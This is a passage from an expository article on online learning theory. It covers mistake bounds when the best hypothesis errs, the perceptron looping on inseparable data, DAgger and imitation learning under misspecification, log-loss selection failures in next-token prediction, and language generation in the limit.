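A bound of order √(dT) grows with T even when the best hypothesis errs only a few times. The totals that Filmus and colleagues calculated for two constant predictions, with a limit on k and none on T, have a counterpart for every class with at least two hypotheses. The lowest possible worst-case number of expected errors is

k + Θ(√(kd) + d),

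where Θ means "of this order, up to constant factors". For a deterministic learner the number is about 2k, plus terms of order d and at most √(kd).

The optimal deterministic learner resembles halving, but it lets each hypothesis err k times and removes it from the pool at error k + 1. Halving is the case k = 0. For each input, the learner compares the pools that would remain under the two possible labels, keeping track of how many more errors each hypothesis may make. It predicts the label whose pool has the larger dimension. The dimension is defined here with trees that allow each hypothesis its remaining errors.

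An adversary can force a deterministic learner to make 2k + d errors while some hypothesis makes at most k. The adversary goes down a shattered tree of depth d and contradicts the learner at each input, which forces d − 1 errors before the last level. It then presents the last input 2k + 1 times and contradicts every prediction. One of the two labels appears at most k times in those repetitions, so the hypothesis that gives the other label and agrees with the path above errs at most k times. With the eight thresholds and one permitted error, the inputs could be 4, 6, 7, 7 and 7, and the learner gets all five wrong.

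Filmus and colleagues showed that if the worst-case expected number of errors is M, an adversary can force nearly all of them within about 2M rounds, so the learner does hardly better than random guessing over those rounds.

### When the mistakes still end

The formula k + Θ(√(kd) + d) does not contain T, so the condition for termination with two constant predictions carries over to every class with finite d. The learner's worst-case total is finite if k stays below some fixed limit however long the game runs. If k can grow without limit, so can the total, because an adversary can use a single hypothesis to force close to k errors on any learner. The adversary tosses a fair coin for each label until that hypothesis has erred k times, which takes 2k rounds on average, and the learner is also wrong in half of those rounds.

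The learner does not need to know the limit on k. Filmus and colleagues treat the optimal learners for k = 0, 1, 2 and so on as experts and combine them. The expected total is somewhat higher than when the limit is known, but it remains finite whenever k is bounded. For a finite class, exponential weights with a constant η also keeps the expected total finite without knowing the limit. With η = ln 2, the total is at most about 1.39k + 2 ln N in expectation. This bound exceeds k by at least about 39%, so it does not give sublinear regret when k grows in proportion to T. In both cases, a finite expected total means that there is a last mistake with probability one.

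Computational limits increase the number of mistakes a learner may make before its last one, but they need not prevent it from reaching a last one. For bounded k, the method of Attias and colleagues only checks whether any hypothesis fits the data, and its mistake bound is independent of T but exponential in d + k. Each additional exception can therefore multiply the number of mistakes the bound allows, whereas an optimal learner would make only one or two more.

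The following limits on expected errors are for eight hypotheses, with η chosen to suit each entry:

| Errors of the best hypothesis | T = 10,000 | T = 1,000,000 | T = 100,000,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 in total, however long the game | 18.5 | 18.5 | 18.5 |
| One each at rounds 10, 100, 1,000 and so on | 10.2 | 13.1 | 15.8 |
| 3 in every 8 rounds | 3,852 | 376,020 | 37,510,197 |

In the second row, exceptions become ever rarer, and the error rate of a well-tuned learner tends to zero. In practice this may be as good as the first row, and the limits on mistakes are even lower at these game lengths. But no finite number limits the mistakes over the whole game, so a plan that relies on corrections eventually becoming unnecessary would fail. The two cases would be hard to tell apart from the first million rounds alone.

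The condition concerns errors on the inputs that occur, so the class need not contain the target. In the earlier class, each rule gives yes on exactly one whole number, so the target "always no" is not in it. If the inputs are 1, 2, 3 and so on, the rule that gives yes only on the next number has made no errors so far. So k is zero at every stage, and the Standard Optimal Algorithm makes no mistakes, even though every rule in the class eventually errs. This cannot happen in a finite class, where at least one hypothesis must stop erring if k stays bounded.

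Errors are also counted per round, not per input. The threshold c = 4 differs from "yes only on 4 and 5" on just three inputs, but those inputs recur often enough to produce 3,000 errors. If each had come up only once, the learner's mistakes would have ended.

If there are not too many recurring exceptions of this kind, the learner can enlarge the class to include every rule that differs from some original hypothesis on at most m inputs. No input can appear twice on a path of a tree that the new class shatters, so some original hypothesis disagrees with that path at most m times. The depth of the tree therefore cannot exceed the deterministic bound for m errors, and the new dimension is at most about 2m plus terms in d and √(md). With m = 3, the enlarged class of thresholds contains "yes only on 4 and 5", and the guarantee of a last mistake returns, but the bound allows roughly two further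 mistakes for each exceptional input. This method fails if new exceptional inputs keep appearing, because then no fixed m is large enough.

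## A linear classifier on data no line separates: correcting errors in a loop

Halving and exponential weights keep track of every hypothesis in the class, which is impractical when the class is large. The perceptron, which Frank Rosenblatt introduced in 1958, keeps a single hypothesis and adjusts it after each error. This takes very little computation, and the perceptron has a finite mistake bound if some hypothesis fits the data with a margin. If none fits, the perceptron can do far worse than the best hypothesis, and a sequence that repeats four points in the plane can make it err in every round.

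### The perceptron on four points

The hypotheses here are linear classifiers, which multiply each number in the input by a weight and add up the results to get a score. A linear classifier predicts yes if the score is positive and no if it is negative. For a point (x1, x2) with a constant 1 appended to the input, the score is w0 + w1x1 + w2x2. The points with score zero form a line that separates the yes side from the no side.

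The perceptron starts with all weights at zero. After an error on a yes example it adds the input to the weights, and after an error on a no example it subtracts the input. A score of zero counts as an error.

Let the inputs be the four points (±1, ±1), and let the label be yes if the product of the coordinates is positive. The first pass goes as follows:

| Point | Label | Weights before | Score | Weights after |
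|---|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 1) | yes | (0, 0, 0) | 0 | (1, 1, 1) |
| (1, −1) | no | (1, 1, 1) | 1 | (0, 0, 2) |
| (−1, 1) | no | (0, 0, 2) | 2 | (−1, 1, 1) |
| (−1, −1) | yes | (−1, 1, 1) | −3 | (0, 0, 0) |

The perceptron errs on all four points and its weights return to zero, so every later pass repeats the first. The line with weights (−1, 1, 1) gets only (−1, −1) wrong, and no line gets all four points right, so the best hypothesis errs on one point in four and the perceptron's regret is 3T/4. The perceptron reaches this line in every pass, but the next point is (−1, −1), and the correction moves the weights away again.

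The perceptron errs in all 10,000 rounds. Exponential weights, applied to the 14 label patterns that lines can produce on these points, would make at most about 2,615 errors in expectation.

The perceptron loops because its corrections interfere with each other. Each correction moves the corrected point's score by 3 in the right direction and each of the other three points' scores by 1 in the wrong direction, so the effects cancel once the perceptron has corrected every point. It therefore still errs in every round if the points are reshuffled before each pass. If each point is instead drawn independently at random, the perceptron errs in 48% of rounds on average, so its regret is still linear. The labels follow a simple fixed rule, and no adversary is reacting to the learner.

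### Proving that no line fits

No line fits the data. A linear classifier's score at the midpoint of two points is the average of their scores. If a line fitted, both yes points would have positive scores, and so would their midpoint, (0, 0). But the two no points would have negative scores and have the same midpoint, so the score at (0, 0) would have to be both positive and negative.

Linear programming, a standard method for optimizing under linear inequalities, can answer the same question for any finite data set. Shalev-Shwartz and Ben-David (2014), in *Understanding Machine Learning*, require a score of at least 1 on every yes example and at most −1 on every no example. This is no stricter than requiring the right sign, because weights that get every sign right can be scaled up to meet it without changing any prediction. The program either finds suitable weights or shows that none exist.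 Megiddo (1988) notes in *On the Complexity of Polyhedral Separability* that this takes polynomial time, so the check is feasible for large data sets.

When no line fits the data, a short certificate can prove it. To construct one, we reverse the sign of every number, including the constant, in each input labelled "no" and leave the "yes" inputs unchanged. Harks (2026) states in *A Robust Perceptron Cycling Theorem and Applications* that the data are inseparable exactly when some weighted average of the resulting vectors is zero. For the four points, the vectors are (1, 1, 1), (−1, −1, 1), (−1, 1, −1) and (1, −1, −1), and their plain average is zero. A line that fitted the data would give each of these vectors a positive score, so their average would also score above zero, but the zero vector scores zero. For points in the plane, a certificate never needs more than four examples, however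 large the data set.

A loop in the perceptron's weights likewise proves that no line separates the data. If the weights return to an earlier value, the corrections made in between add up to zero, which cannot happen when a line separates the data.

A certificate that no line separates the examples seen so far remains valid whatever examples come later, but a successful fit is provisional because the next example may leave no line that fits them all.

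When no line separates the data, linear programming does not find the line with the fewest errors. *Understanding Machine Learning* describes finding that line as NP-hard when the number of dimensions can grow, so no efficient method is known and probably none exists. Even when it is easy to show that the best hypothesis makes errors, it can therefore be hard to find out how many.

### Novikoff's bound and what survives without a fit

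Suppose now that a line does fit. Scale its weights to a vector u of length 1. The margin γ is the smallest score, counted in the right direction, that u gives to any example, and R is the length of the longest input. In 1962 Novikoff showed that the perceptron makes at most R²/γ² errors. Mohri and Rostamizadeh (2013), in *Perceptron Mistake Bounds*, give a short proof, which rests on two observations about the weights w after M errors:

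- Each correction raises u·w, the sum of the products of matching entries, by at least γ. So u·w is at least Mγ.
- Each correction raises the squared length of w by at most R², because the score was zero or had the wrong sign. So the length of w is at most R√M.

Since u has length 1, u·w cannot exceed the length of w. Therefore Mγ ≤ R√M, and M ≤ R²/γ².

Ben-David and colleagues showed that the Littlestone dimension of linear classifiers with margin γ, on inputs of length at most 1, is 1/γ². So if the number of features is unlimited, no deterministic learner can guarantee fewer mistakes than the perceptron does. Without a margin, the dimension is infinite, because linear classifiers can reproduce the thresholds between 0 and 1, which have infinite Littlestone dimension.

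As with halving, one of the two observations depends on having a hypothesis that fits the data. The length of w is at most R√M on any data, but no u has a positive margin on the four points, so u·w need not grow.

The weights stay bounded on inseparable data. Block and Levin (1970), in *On the boundedness of an iterative procedure*, proved this result, known as the perceptron cycling theorem, for any finite set of examples. Amaldi and Hauser (2005), in *Boundedness Theorems for the Relaxation Method*, later showed how to calculate a bound from the data. On the four points, the length of w never exceeds 2, whatever the order. Despite the theorem's name, the weights do not have to repeat periodically, as Harks points out. The theorem also does not limit the number of corrections.

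Gelfand, Chen and colleagues (2010) draw a further consequence from it in *On Herding and the Perceptron Cycling Theorem*. They multiply each true label (+1 or −1) by one of the input features and average over all T rounds, then do the same with the predicted labels. The difference between the two averages shrinks in proportion to 1/T. On the four points, the averages agree exactly after every pass if the zero score counts as a no. The perceptron predicts yes twice and no twice, matching the label counts, but every prediction is wrong.

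Freund and Schapire (1999), in *Large Margin Classification Using the Perceptron Algorithm*, bound the number of errors. For any vector u of length 1 and any positive γ, an example's shortfall is the amount by which its score under u, counted as positive when the sign is correct and negative when it is wrong, falls below γ, or zero if it does not. If D is the square root of the sum of the squared shortfalls, the perceptron makes at most ((R + D)/γ)² errors. They prove this by giving each example its own extra feature, which makes the data separable, so Novikoff's bound applies. The extra features do not affect the predictions, because each appears only once.

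This bound is useful when exceptions are rare. With R = 1 and γ = 0.1, Novikoff's bound is 100 errors. One exception as far as possible on the wrong side of the line raises it to 441, and a hundred such exceptions raise it to 14,400. If no more exceptions occur, the classifier makes at most 14,400 errors over any number of rounds, so it eventually stops making them.

If exceptions keep recurring, D keeps growing. On the four points, the scores, counted as positive when correct, average zero over a pass for every u, so the average shortfall is at least γ. D is then at least γ√T, and the bound exceeds T, which makes it useless because no learner can make more than T errors in T rounds. Mohri and Rostamizadeh also give a bound based on the plain sum of the shortfalls, and it fails in the same way. The best line misclassifies only one point per pass, but the shortfall on that point is four times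 the line's margin on the other three. Setting all weights to zero, which classifies nothing, gives the same total shortfall. Bounds of this type therefore cannot show that the perceptron does nearly as well as the line with the fewest errors.

### Adding the product as a feature

The four points become separable if the product x1x2 is added as a fourth input. The perceptron's first pass is now:

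| Point | Label | Extended input | Score | Weights after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 1) | yes | (1, 1, 1, 1) | 0 | (1, 1, 1, 1) |
| (1, −1) | no | (1, 1, −1, −1) | 0 | (0, 0, 2, 2) |
| (−1, 1) | no | (1, −1, 1, −1) | 0 | (−1, 1, 1, 3) |
| (−1, −1) | yes | (1, −1, −1, 1) | 0 | (0, 0, 0, 4) |

From then on the score is 4x1x2, which always has the right sign, so enlarging the class has stopped the perceptron's errors. Every input has squared length 4, and u = (0, 0, 0, 1) has margin 1, so Novikoff's bound is 4, which is the number of errors the perceptron made.

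The extended inputs are perpendicular to each other, so correcting one point no longer changes the scores of the others. This ends the loop, but the learner learns nothing about the other points from a correction on one. On these four points the enlarged class can produce all 16 label patterns, and the perceptron needed one correction for each point. The Littlestone dimension on these points rises only from 3 to 4, and the mistakes are now guaranteed to end.

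### The price of not knowing which feature to add

We knew which feature to add because we knew how the labels were defined. Suppose instead that the input has 20 coordinates, each 1 or −1, and the label depends on the product of some unknown subset of them. If someone supplies the right product as an extra feature, R² is 22, the margin is 1, and the perceptron makes at most 22 errors. If we don't know the right product, we could add the product of every subset, which gives 2^20 features, or about a million. The feature vectors of any two different inputs are then perpendicular, so the perceptron makes one error on each distinct input, up to about a million in total.

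Novikoff's bound does not depend on the number of features, as *Learning Depth-3 Circuits with Polynomial Savings* (2026) notes when applying it. But extra features usually make the input vectors longer. Here they raise R² from 22 to about a million while the margin stays at 1.

Many of these errors come from letting the perceptron combine the products in any weighted sum. Halving over the 2^20 rules that each use a single product would make at most 20 errors, but it relies on knowing that the target is one of those rules.

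*Efficiency versus Convergence of Boolean Kernels for On-Line Learning Algorithms* (Khardon, Roth and Servedio, 2011) studied a similar enlargement for inputs made of n yes/no features. Adding every conjunction, such as "feature 1 is on and feature 3 is off", produces 3^n features. A kernel, a formula that compares two inputs without listing these features, keeps the computation manageable. Here the kernel equals the number of conjunctions true of both inputs, which is 2^s, where s is the number of original features on which they agree.

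The kernel saves computation but does not reduce the number of mistakes. Khardon and colleagues take the target "all n features are on", which the plain perceptron learns with a number of mistakes polynomial in n. When they add all conjunctions of "on" features as inputs, the perceptron can make more than e^(n/9600) mistakes. Their sequence starts with an example that has every feature off, followed by one that has every feature on. The perceptron errs on both, and after the two corrections, every conjunction that requires at least one feature has a weight of 1. The later examples have few features in common, so each needs its own correction. This lower bound is large only when n is very large, and is about 22,000 at n = 96,000.

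Littlestone's Winnow algorithm, which multiplies weights where the perceptron adds to them, would make far fewer mistakes with these features. But Khardon and colleagues proved that no efficient program can simulate Winnow on these features unless there are efficient solutions to a large class of counting problems widely believed to be intractable.

These are worst cases, and adding features often works well in practice. Freund and Schapire found that kernels greatly improved the perceptron's accuracy on images of handwritten digits.

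Another way to enlarge the class is to allow two lines. The two yes points lie between a pair of parallel lines, and the two no points lie outside them. But Megiddo proved that deciding whether two boundaries can separate a data set is NP-complete when the number of dimensions is not fixed. With only one boundary, the question can be answered quickly by linear programming.

A certificate that no line fits does not determine which feature to add. A feature that is 1 at (1, 1) and 0 everywhere else would also make the four points separable. Every classifier that uses this feature and fits the four points predicts no at (2, 2), while the weights learned with the product feature predict yes. We cannot tell from the four labeled points which prediction is right.

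## Imitating an expert the learner cannot copy

In the games so far, the learner's predictions affected later inputs only if an adversary chose to react to them. But a self-driving car changes its own inputs by steering. If it steers too far left, the next camera image shows the left edge of the road, and the car has to act on that image.

Imitation learning trains such systems to copy an expert. A policy is a rule that assigns an action to each state, meaning each situation the learner may be in. The hypothesis class is now the set of policies the learner can represent, the target is the expert's policy, and L is the number of steps in a run.

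The simplest method, behavior cloning, records what the expert does and trains a policy to predict the expert's action in each recorded state. A policy that rarely errs on the recording can still do badly on its own, because one error may lead to states the expert never visited. If the policy errs with probability ε in the expert's states, the chance of an error during a run of L steps is at most about Lε. Each error can spoil up to L steps, so a run can average as many as L²ε errors. Suppose a learner predicts a series of yes/no outputs, each from the one before, and errs 1% of the time when the previous output is correct. If it must use its own previous outputs, and one slip makes all later outputs wrong until another slip reverses it, it averages about 29 errors in 100 steps.

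### DAgger

Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2011), in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*, proposed a correction loop called DAgger, short for Dataset Aggregation:

1. The expert performs the task, and the learner trains a first policy on the recording.
2. The current policy performs the task.
3. The expert labels each state that the policy reached with the action the expert would have taken there.
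4. The learner adds these examples to all the earlier ones, retrains on the whole set and goes back to step 2.

At the end, the learner keeps whichever policy did best in validation runs.

DAgger is an online learner as defined in the earlier sections, except that each round consists of whole runs. The loss in a round is the share of steps on which the policy's action differs from the expert's, or a smooth substitute such as squared error. Retraining on all the data selects the policy that would have done best so far. When the only choices are two constant predictions, this is the majority rule, whose regret can grow linearly. Ross and colleagues avoid this by assuming a strongly convex loss, for which the best policy changes only slightly as data accumulate. Regret per round over T rounds then falls roughly as 1/T.

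The guarantee follows in two steps. Let b be the average loss of the best policy in hindsight, judged on the states from all T rounds. The average loss of the learner's T policies, each on the states it reached itself, is b plus the regret per round. At least one of these policies does no worse than the average. After a number of rounds roughly proportional to L, the regret per round is of order 1/L, so this policy's expected number of errors per run is at most

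L × b + a constant.

(This assumes unlimited runs in each round. With a few runs per round, the basic proof needs a number of rounds of order L².)

More rounds reduce the regret but do not reduce b. If b is 5% and a run has 1,000 steps, the guarantee allows about 50 errors per run after either a thousand rounds or a million. If the class contains the expert's policy, b is zero.

How much these errors matter depends on the task. Let u be the most that one wrong action can add to the total cost if the expert takes over immediately afterwards. The learner's cost exceeds the expert's by at most u × L × b plus a constant. u is small if the expert can recover within a few steps, but it can be as large as L if an error cannot be undone, and the guarantee is then no better than for behavior cloning. Some imitators therefore stop or ask for help instead of acting. *Learning When to Stop* (2026) gives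 a guarantee for such imitators, but it also weakens as the best available policy becomes more likely to depart from the expert.

### Driving, Super Mario and handwriting

Ross and colleagues tested DAgger on two video games and a reading task. In the racing game Super Tux Kart, a human demonstrated the steering on a track that floats in space, so the kart can fall off. The learner computed the steering angle as a weighted sum of the pixel values in a 25 × 19 image. Each round added one lap, or about 1,000 examples. Behavior cloning did not improve with more laps, because the human's laps were all similar and showed no recoveries from mistakes. With SMILe, an earlier interactive method, the kart still fell about twice per lap after 20 rounds. With DAgger, it almost never fell after 5 rounds and never fell after 15. A weighted sum of pixels presumably cannot reproduce a human's steering exactly,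 so b was probably above zero, but the remaining differences did not make the kart fall on this track.

In Super Mario Bros., the expert was a planning program that had access to the game's internal state and could simulate the consequences of each action. The learner had only image features and recent actions, and used four linear classifiers to decide which buttons to press. Stages were about 4,250 units long. After 20 rounds of 5,000 examples each, DAgger's policy covered 2,980 units on average, or 3,030 if the expert shared control in the early rounds. Under behavior cloning, Mario often got stuck against obstacles. The expert always jumped well before reaching them, so the recordings never showed how to get away from one.

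The reading task was to identify handwritten words letter by letter, using the prediction for the previous letter as a clue. The data contained about 52,000 letters. A linear classifier that ignored the previous letter got 82% right. Adding the previous letter, but training only with correct previous letters, raised this to 83.6%, and DAgger raised it to 85.5%.

Training on the learner's own states helped in all three experiments. The experiments do not show how many of the remaining errors came from the hypothesis class rather than from limited data.

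### Three sources of error

Espinosa-Dice, Choudhury and colleagues (2025), in *Efficient Imitation Under Misspecification*, divide the gap between learner and expert into three parts:

- Optimization error arises when training fails to find the best policy in the class.
- Finite-sample error arises because the expert has given only so many demonstrations.
- Misspecification error remains because the class does not contain the expert's policy.

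More computation or a better algorithm can reduce the first, and more demonstrations can reduce the second. The third depends only on the expert and the class.

Robots often face misspecification. At an intersection, a human driver understands hand gestures that a car's software may not recognize. Developers often train walking robots to copy an expert that exists only in simulation and uses information no real sensor provides. A humanoid robot's joints and proportions differ from a person's, so it cannot reproduce every human movement. Even if a person demonstrates by remotely controlling a robot of the same model, wear and manufacturing differences can prevent the learning robot from reproducing the behavior.

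The paper's tournament method, STILE, shows what remains when optimization is perfect. It assumes that the learner knows how the environment responds to every action, and so can calculate how often each policy would visit each state and take each action there. For every pair of policies, STILE finds the test that best tells them apart. It then selects the policy whose worst result on these tests, compared with the expert's demonstrations, is smallest. Let Δ be the distance between the expert's frequencies of states and actions and those of the nearest policy in the class, on a scale from 0 to 2. With N policies, m demonstrated steps and rewards between 0 and 1 per step, the learner's total reward falls short of the expert's by at most

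3LΔ + a term of order L√(ln(N/δ)/m),

with probability 1 − δ. (The paper uses an endless run with discounted rewards, for which L is the effective length.)

As m grows, the second term, which is the finite-sample error, vanishes and leaves only the first, which is due to misspecification. If L is 100 and Δ is 0.02, the first term allows a shortfall of 6 out of a possible 100. The nearest policy in the class could fall short by at most 2, so even with unlimited data, the bound on the learner's shortfall is three times as large.

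STILE is impractical because a million policies would give about 500 billion pairs. No other method can be efficient in every case either. Espinosa-Dice and colleagues cite a lower bound that Jia and colleagues proved in 2024 for runs of L steps with two possible actions per step. There are classes of up to 2^L policies, with the expert outside the class, in which finding a nearly optimal policy takes a number of queries proportional to the size of the class. For 30 steps, that can be a billion queries to the expert or the environment, even if the expert reveals how much total reward to expect after each action. *Agnostic Reinforcement Learning* (2025), a thesis on learning without realizability, also reports that a few such queries help greatly if the class contains the expert's policy, but in general cannot improve the guarantee if it does not.

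### Practicing in states the learner can reach

Practical methods need further structure in the problem. Espinosa-Dice and colleagues study inverse reinforcement learning, which alternates between looking for a reward function that favors the expert's behavior over the learner's and training the learner to earn more of that reward. Earlier methods started practice runs from states in the expert's demonstrations to avoid searching the whole environment.

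Practicing from states the expert reaches works if the learner can copy the expert, but otherwise the practice may be wasted. A humanoid robot might learn to complete a backflip from the halfway point but never be able to reach that point. A robot arm may bring a peg close to a hole and then fail to insert it, because it lacks a person's sense of touch.

DAgger can fail for a similar reason. Suppose each run has 100 steps and starts at a fork. The expert takes a ledge, where the right action depends on gusts of wind that the learner cannot sense, so every available policy errs on at least 10% of the 99 steps there. The other path is a road, where the learner could copy the expert perfectly. A policy that took the road would differ from the expert once per run, at the fork. But DAgger's data start with the expert's runs, which are all on the ledge. On those states, a policy that chose the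 road would get the fork wrong and do no better on the rest. The best policy in hindsight therefore takes the ledge, the next run follows it, and the data never include the road. DAgger settles at 9.9 errors per run, although the class contains a policy that would make only one. Its guarantee still holds, because b measures policies on the states the learner has visited.

Espinosa-Dice and colleagues propose starting practice from states that the best policy within the learner's reach would visit. Since nobody knows that policy in advance, their algorithm, GUITAR, uses other data as a stand-in, such as imperfect demonstrations by the same kind of robot. When practice starts from the expert's states and demonstrations are unlimited, its shortfall is at most

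L × e + L² × a + a term that vanishes with more updates of the reward function.

Here a is the optimization error, which more practice reduces. The misspecification error e is the largest gap, over all policies and reward functions, between the improvement possible with a free choice of action in every state and the improvement possible with a policy in the class. It can be as large as L. If e stays below a constant, the loss from misspecification grows only in proportion to L. The paper notes that its analysis ignores whether a policy can recover from its mistakes, which may be impossible on cliff-like problems.

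They tested GUITAR in simulations against behavior cloning and two versions of inverse reinforcement learning, one that practiced from the normal starting point and one from the expert's states:

| Obstacle to copying | Extra data for GUITAR | Result |
|---|---|---|
| A wall blocks the expert's route through a maze, so a four-legged robot has to take another | Runs by a policy trained in the blocked maze | Only GUITAR, among the interactive methods, learned to solve the maze |
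| The run ends after 50 steps, before the robot can reach the second half of the maze | The expert's runs up to the time limit | GUITAR learned faster than practice from the expert's states |
| The robot's limbs and joint ranges differ from the expert's, such as a thigh 50% larger | Runs by a policy trained on the altered robot | GUITAR learned faster than practice from the normal start |

In the third test, the learner could not start from the expert's states, because its body did not fit them. Behavior cloning did poorly throughout.

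These tests favored GUITAR because its extra data came from a policy that already performed well under the learner's own constraints. They are good evidence that the choice of practice states matters, but weaker evidence that a developer without such a policy could find the right states.

### Next-token prediction when a model matches

Language models generate text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, so training a model to predict the next token of existing text is a form of behavior cloning. The state is the text so far, and the expert is whatever produced the text. Rohatgi, Block and colleagues (2025), in *Computational-Statistical Tradeoffs at the Next-Token Prediction Barrier*, studied how the error on a whole sequence depends on its length L.

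They measure this error by the squared Hellinger distance, D². For each possible sequence, they square the difference between the square roots of the probabilities that the expert and the model give it, and D² is the sum of these squares. D² is 0 if the two distributions agree and 2 if they have no sequence in common. If a grader scores each output between 0 and 1, the model's average score is at most D below the expert's.

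The standard training objective is log-loss, which is minus the logarithm of the probability that the model gives to the correct token, summed over all tokens. If one of N models matches the expert exactly, training on m sequences gives, with probability 1 − δ,

D² ≤ 2 ln(N/δ)/m.

Foster, Block and Misra proved this in 2024. With a million models, 100,000 sequences and 99% confidence, D is at most about 0.02, whether the sequences have ten tokens or ten thousand. The bound doesn't depend on length because the log-losses of the tokens add up to the log-loss of the whole sequence, so training selects the model under which the complete sequences are most likely. The L²ε figure for behavior cloning took the error rate per step as given, but here that rate falls as sequences get longer, because each example carries more evidence.

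Experiments on language models with 1.5 to 3 billion parameters agree with this result. In *When Does Online Imitation Learning Help in LLM Post-Training?*, Zhang, Gai and colleagues (2026) made an expert by applying reinforcement learning to a base model, then trained a fresh copy of the base model, the student, on the expert's answers. The student can match this expert because both have the same architecture, and it reached the expert's accuracy on arithmetic puzzles and mathematics problems. On-policy distillation, in which the student generates its own answers and learns from the probabilities the expert assigns to them, was neither more accurate nor faster. But when the examples for school mathematics came from DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp, a much stronger model that gets over 95% right, the student fell well short of it. The stronger expert also differs from the student in style and training,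 so the experiment does not fully isolate the effect of misspecification.

### How log-loss can choose the worse model

Rohatgi and colleagues show that when no model in the class matches the expert, log-loss training can do worse than the best model in the class by a factor that grows with L. The numbers below come from an adaptation of their proof, which uses a class of only two models.

Each answer has 100 tokens. Both models answer 69.9% of prompts perfectly and differ on the rest:

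| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1% of prompts | each token is right with probability 1/2 | always right |
| 30% of prompts | always right | first token wrong one time in five, the rest right |
| Wrong answers overall | 0.1% | 6% |
| Average log-loss per prompt | 0.0693 | 0.0669 |

Model A gives far fewer wrong answers, but model B has the lower log-loss, so with enough data training selects B. A gives the right answer a probability of 2^−100 on its few bad prompts, so its log-loss on each is 100 × ln 2, or about 69. A user would count each of those answers as one failure, but log-loss is summed over every token. If answers were 50 tokens long, A's average loss would be only 0.0347, and training would select A.

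Measured by D², B is about 32 times as far from the expert as A. In the same construction with longer answers, the factor grows in proportion to L. If a model gives probability zero to something the expert does, its log-loss is infinite, and the factor can be arbitrarily large.

Rohatgi and colleagues also prove that if no token is more than W times as likely under the expert as under any model, the factor is at most of order L log W, for a fixed chance of failure. When the expert's token probabilities are available, mixing them into the model's during training removes the dependence on W and makes the factor of order L, ignoring logarithmic terms.

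### What a better method could achieve

The ρ-estimator, which Baraud and Birgé developed in statistics, gives a factor that does not depend on L. It compares models in pairs, as STILE does, but doesn't require knowledge of how the environment works. For each example, it computes the ratio of the probabilities that the two models assign to the whole sequence and converts this ratio into a score between −1 and 1, so no single example can dominate. In the example above, A loses at most 1 on each of its bad prompts instead of 69, or 0.001 on average, while B loses about 0.017 on the other prompts where they differ. The ρ-estimator therefore selects A.

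The model chosen by the ρ-estimator has a squared distance D² from the expert of at most a constant times that of the best model in the class, plus a term that vanishes with more data. Apart from the constant, no method that selects a model from the class can do better. But the ρ-estimator has to search for a model that compares well with every other model in the class, which is impractical for large classes.

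Changing the loss on individual tokens cannot achieve the same result. Rohatgi and colleagues proved that any method that chooses its rule for each position in turn, without looking ahead, can lose a factor of order L, even with unlimited data. This result covers losses summed over tokens when each position has its own parameters, and some interactive methods. But in the example used in the proof, the best model's error is only 2^−L, so multiplying it by L would do no practical harm. The two-model example is better evidence of a practical problem because it doesn't rely on such tiny errors.

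There is also a computational obstacle. Rohatgi and colleagues consider models that predict each token from a weighted combination of fixed features and can be trained efficiently with log loss. They assume, as cryptographers do, that learning which coordinates' product determines the label (as in the perceptron section) is computationally hard when some labels are wrong. Under this assumption, no efficient algorithm can guarantee a constant factor, a factor of log L, or any other factor that grows more slowly than every fixed positive power of L. A factor of √L remains possible.

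For a vocabulary of two tokens, they give an algorithm that reduces the factor to order L/K by learning blocks of K tokens at a time. It runs in polynomial time for any fixed K, but the running time rises steeply as K grows.

### Matching the expert's results instead of its actions

These limits apply to a learner that has to reproduce the expert's distribution of outputs. A learner that only has to do the task as well as the expert may need a less expressive class, because it doesn't have to copy the complicated ways an expert may choose between equally good actions. *When Does On-Policy Interaction Help?* (Viano, Moulin and colleagues, 2026) presents OVI, an algorithm in which the learner represents the expert's value function, which is the expected total reward if the learner takes a given action and the expert then continues. Like DAgger, OVI asks the expert for actions in states the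 learner reaches. If the class of value functions contains the expert's, OVI can come as close to the expert's total reward as desired, even when the learner could not represent the expert's policy.

This result requires interaction. Viano and colleagues proved that when a learner has only recordings, the number of demonstrations it needs can grow with the number of states or the complexity of the expert's policy class. In simulated control tasks, OVI did better than DAgger and behavior cloning, most clearly when the learner's network was much smaller than the expert's. This approach alone would not help a car that cannot recognize a hand gesture, because the value of driving on also depends on the gesture.

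Zhang and colleagues found that interaction with the expert can help even in one-step tasks, where errors cannot build up. Suppose an expert solves a problem by a compressed argument 99.9% of the time and by a simple one otherwise, and the student can learn only the simple one. Only one demonstration in a thousand is then useful to the student. If the student instead proposes its own answers and sees how probable the expert finds each of them, it can discover that the simple argument is the best it can produce. Zhang and colleagues proved that this works if the expert's probabilities agree with the true quality of answers, or depart from it only in ways the student cannot exploit. If the expert gives a wrong answer that the student can produce a higher probability than the simple argument, the student may learn the wrong answer.

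## Generating valid sentences when the examples fit no listed language

A learner whose only task is to produce valid sentences doesn't have to copy anyone's choices. *Language Generation in the Limit* (Kleinberg and Mullainathan, 2024) models this task as a game without probabilities. A language is any infinite set of strings, such as the grammatical sentences of English or the even numbers. The hypothesis class is a numbered, possibly infinite list of languages. An adversary secretly picks a target language from the list and shows its strings one at a time, in any order, as long as every string eventually appears. After each example, the learner outputs a string. The output is valid if it belongs to the target and has not yet appeared as an example. Any other output is a mistake.

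Nobody tells the learner whether its outputs are valid. *Polynomial-Time Mistake-Bounded Language Generation* (2026) notes that this differs from online prediction, where the learner sees the right answer after every round. The learner can check whether a string belongs to a particular language on the list, but the examples are its only evidence about the target.

Even so, Kleinberg and Mullainathan proved that one algorithm eventually stops making mistakes on every such list, whatever the target language and the order of the examples. They call this generation in the limit.

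Naming the target is much harder, and Mark Gold showed in 1967 that no learner can do it in general, even in the limit. Suppose the list contains every arithmetic progression of integers that continues upward forever, including those that also continue downward forever. The adversary shows 0, 1, 2 and so on until the learner guesses "everything from 0 up". It then shows −1 and continues upward until the learner guesses "everything from −1 up", and so on. If the learner never makes one of these guesses, the adversary keeps counting upward and the learner never names the target. Otherwise the adversary eventually shows every integer, and the learner guesses wrong infinitely often. Generating from the same list is easy. After seeing 3 and 7, the learner can output 11, 15, 19 and so on, because every progression on the list that contains 3 and 7 also contains these numbers.

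### Why the mistakes end

A learner that trusts the first language until an example contradicts it, then moves to the next, fails if an earlier language contains the whole target. Suppose the first language is all whole numbers and the target is the even numbers. No example will ever contradict the first language, so the learner may output odd numbers forever, though a single correction would expose the error.

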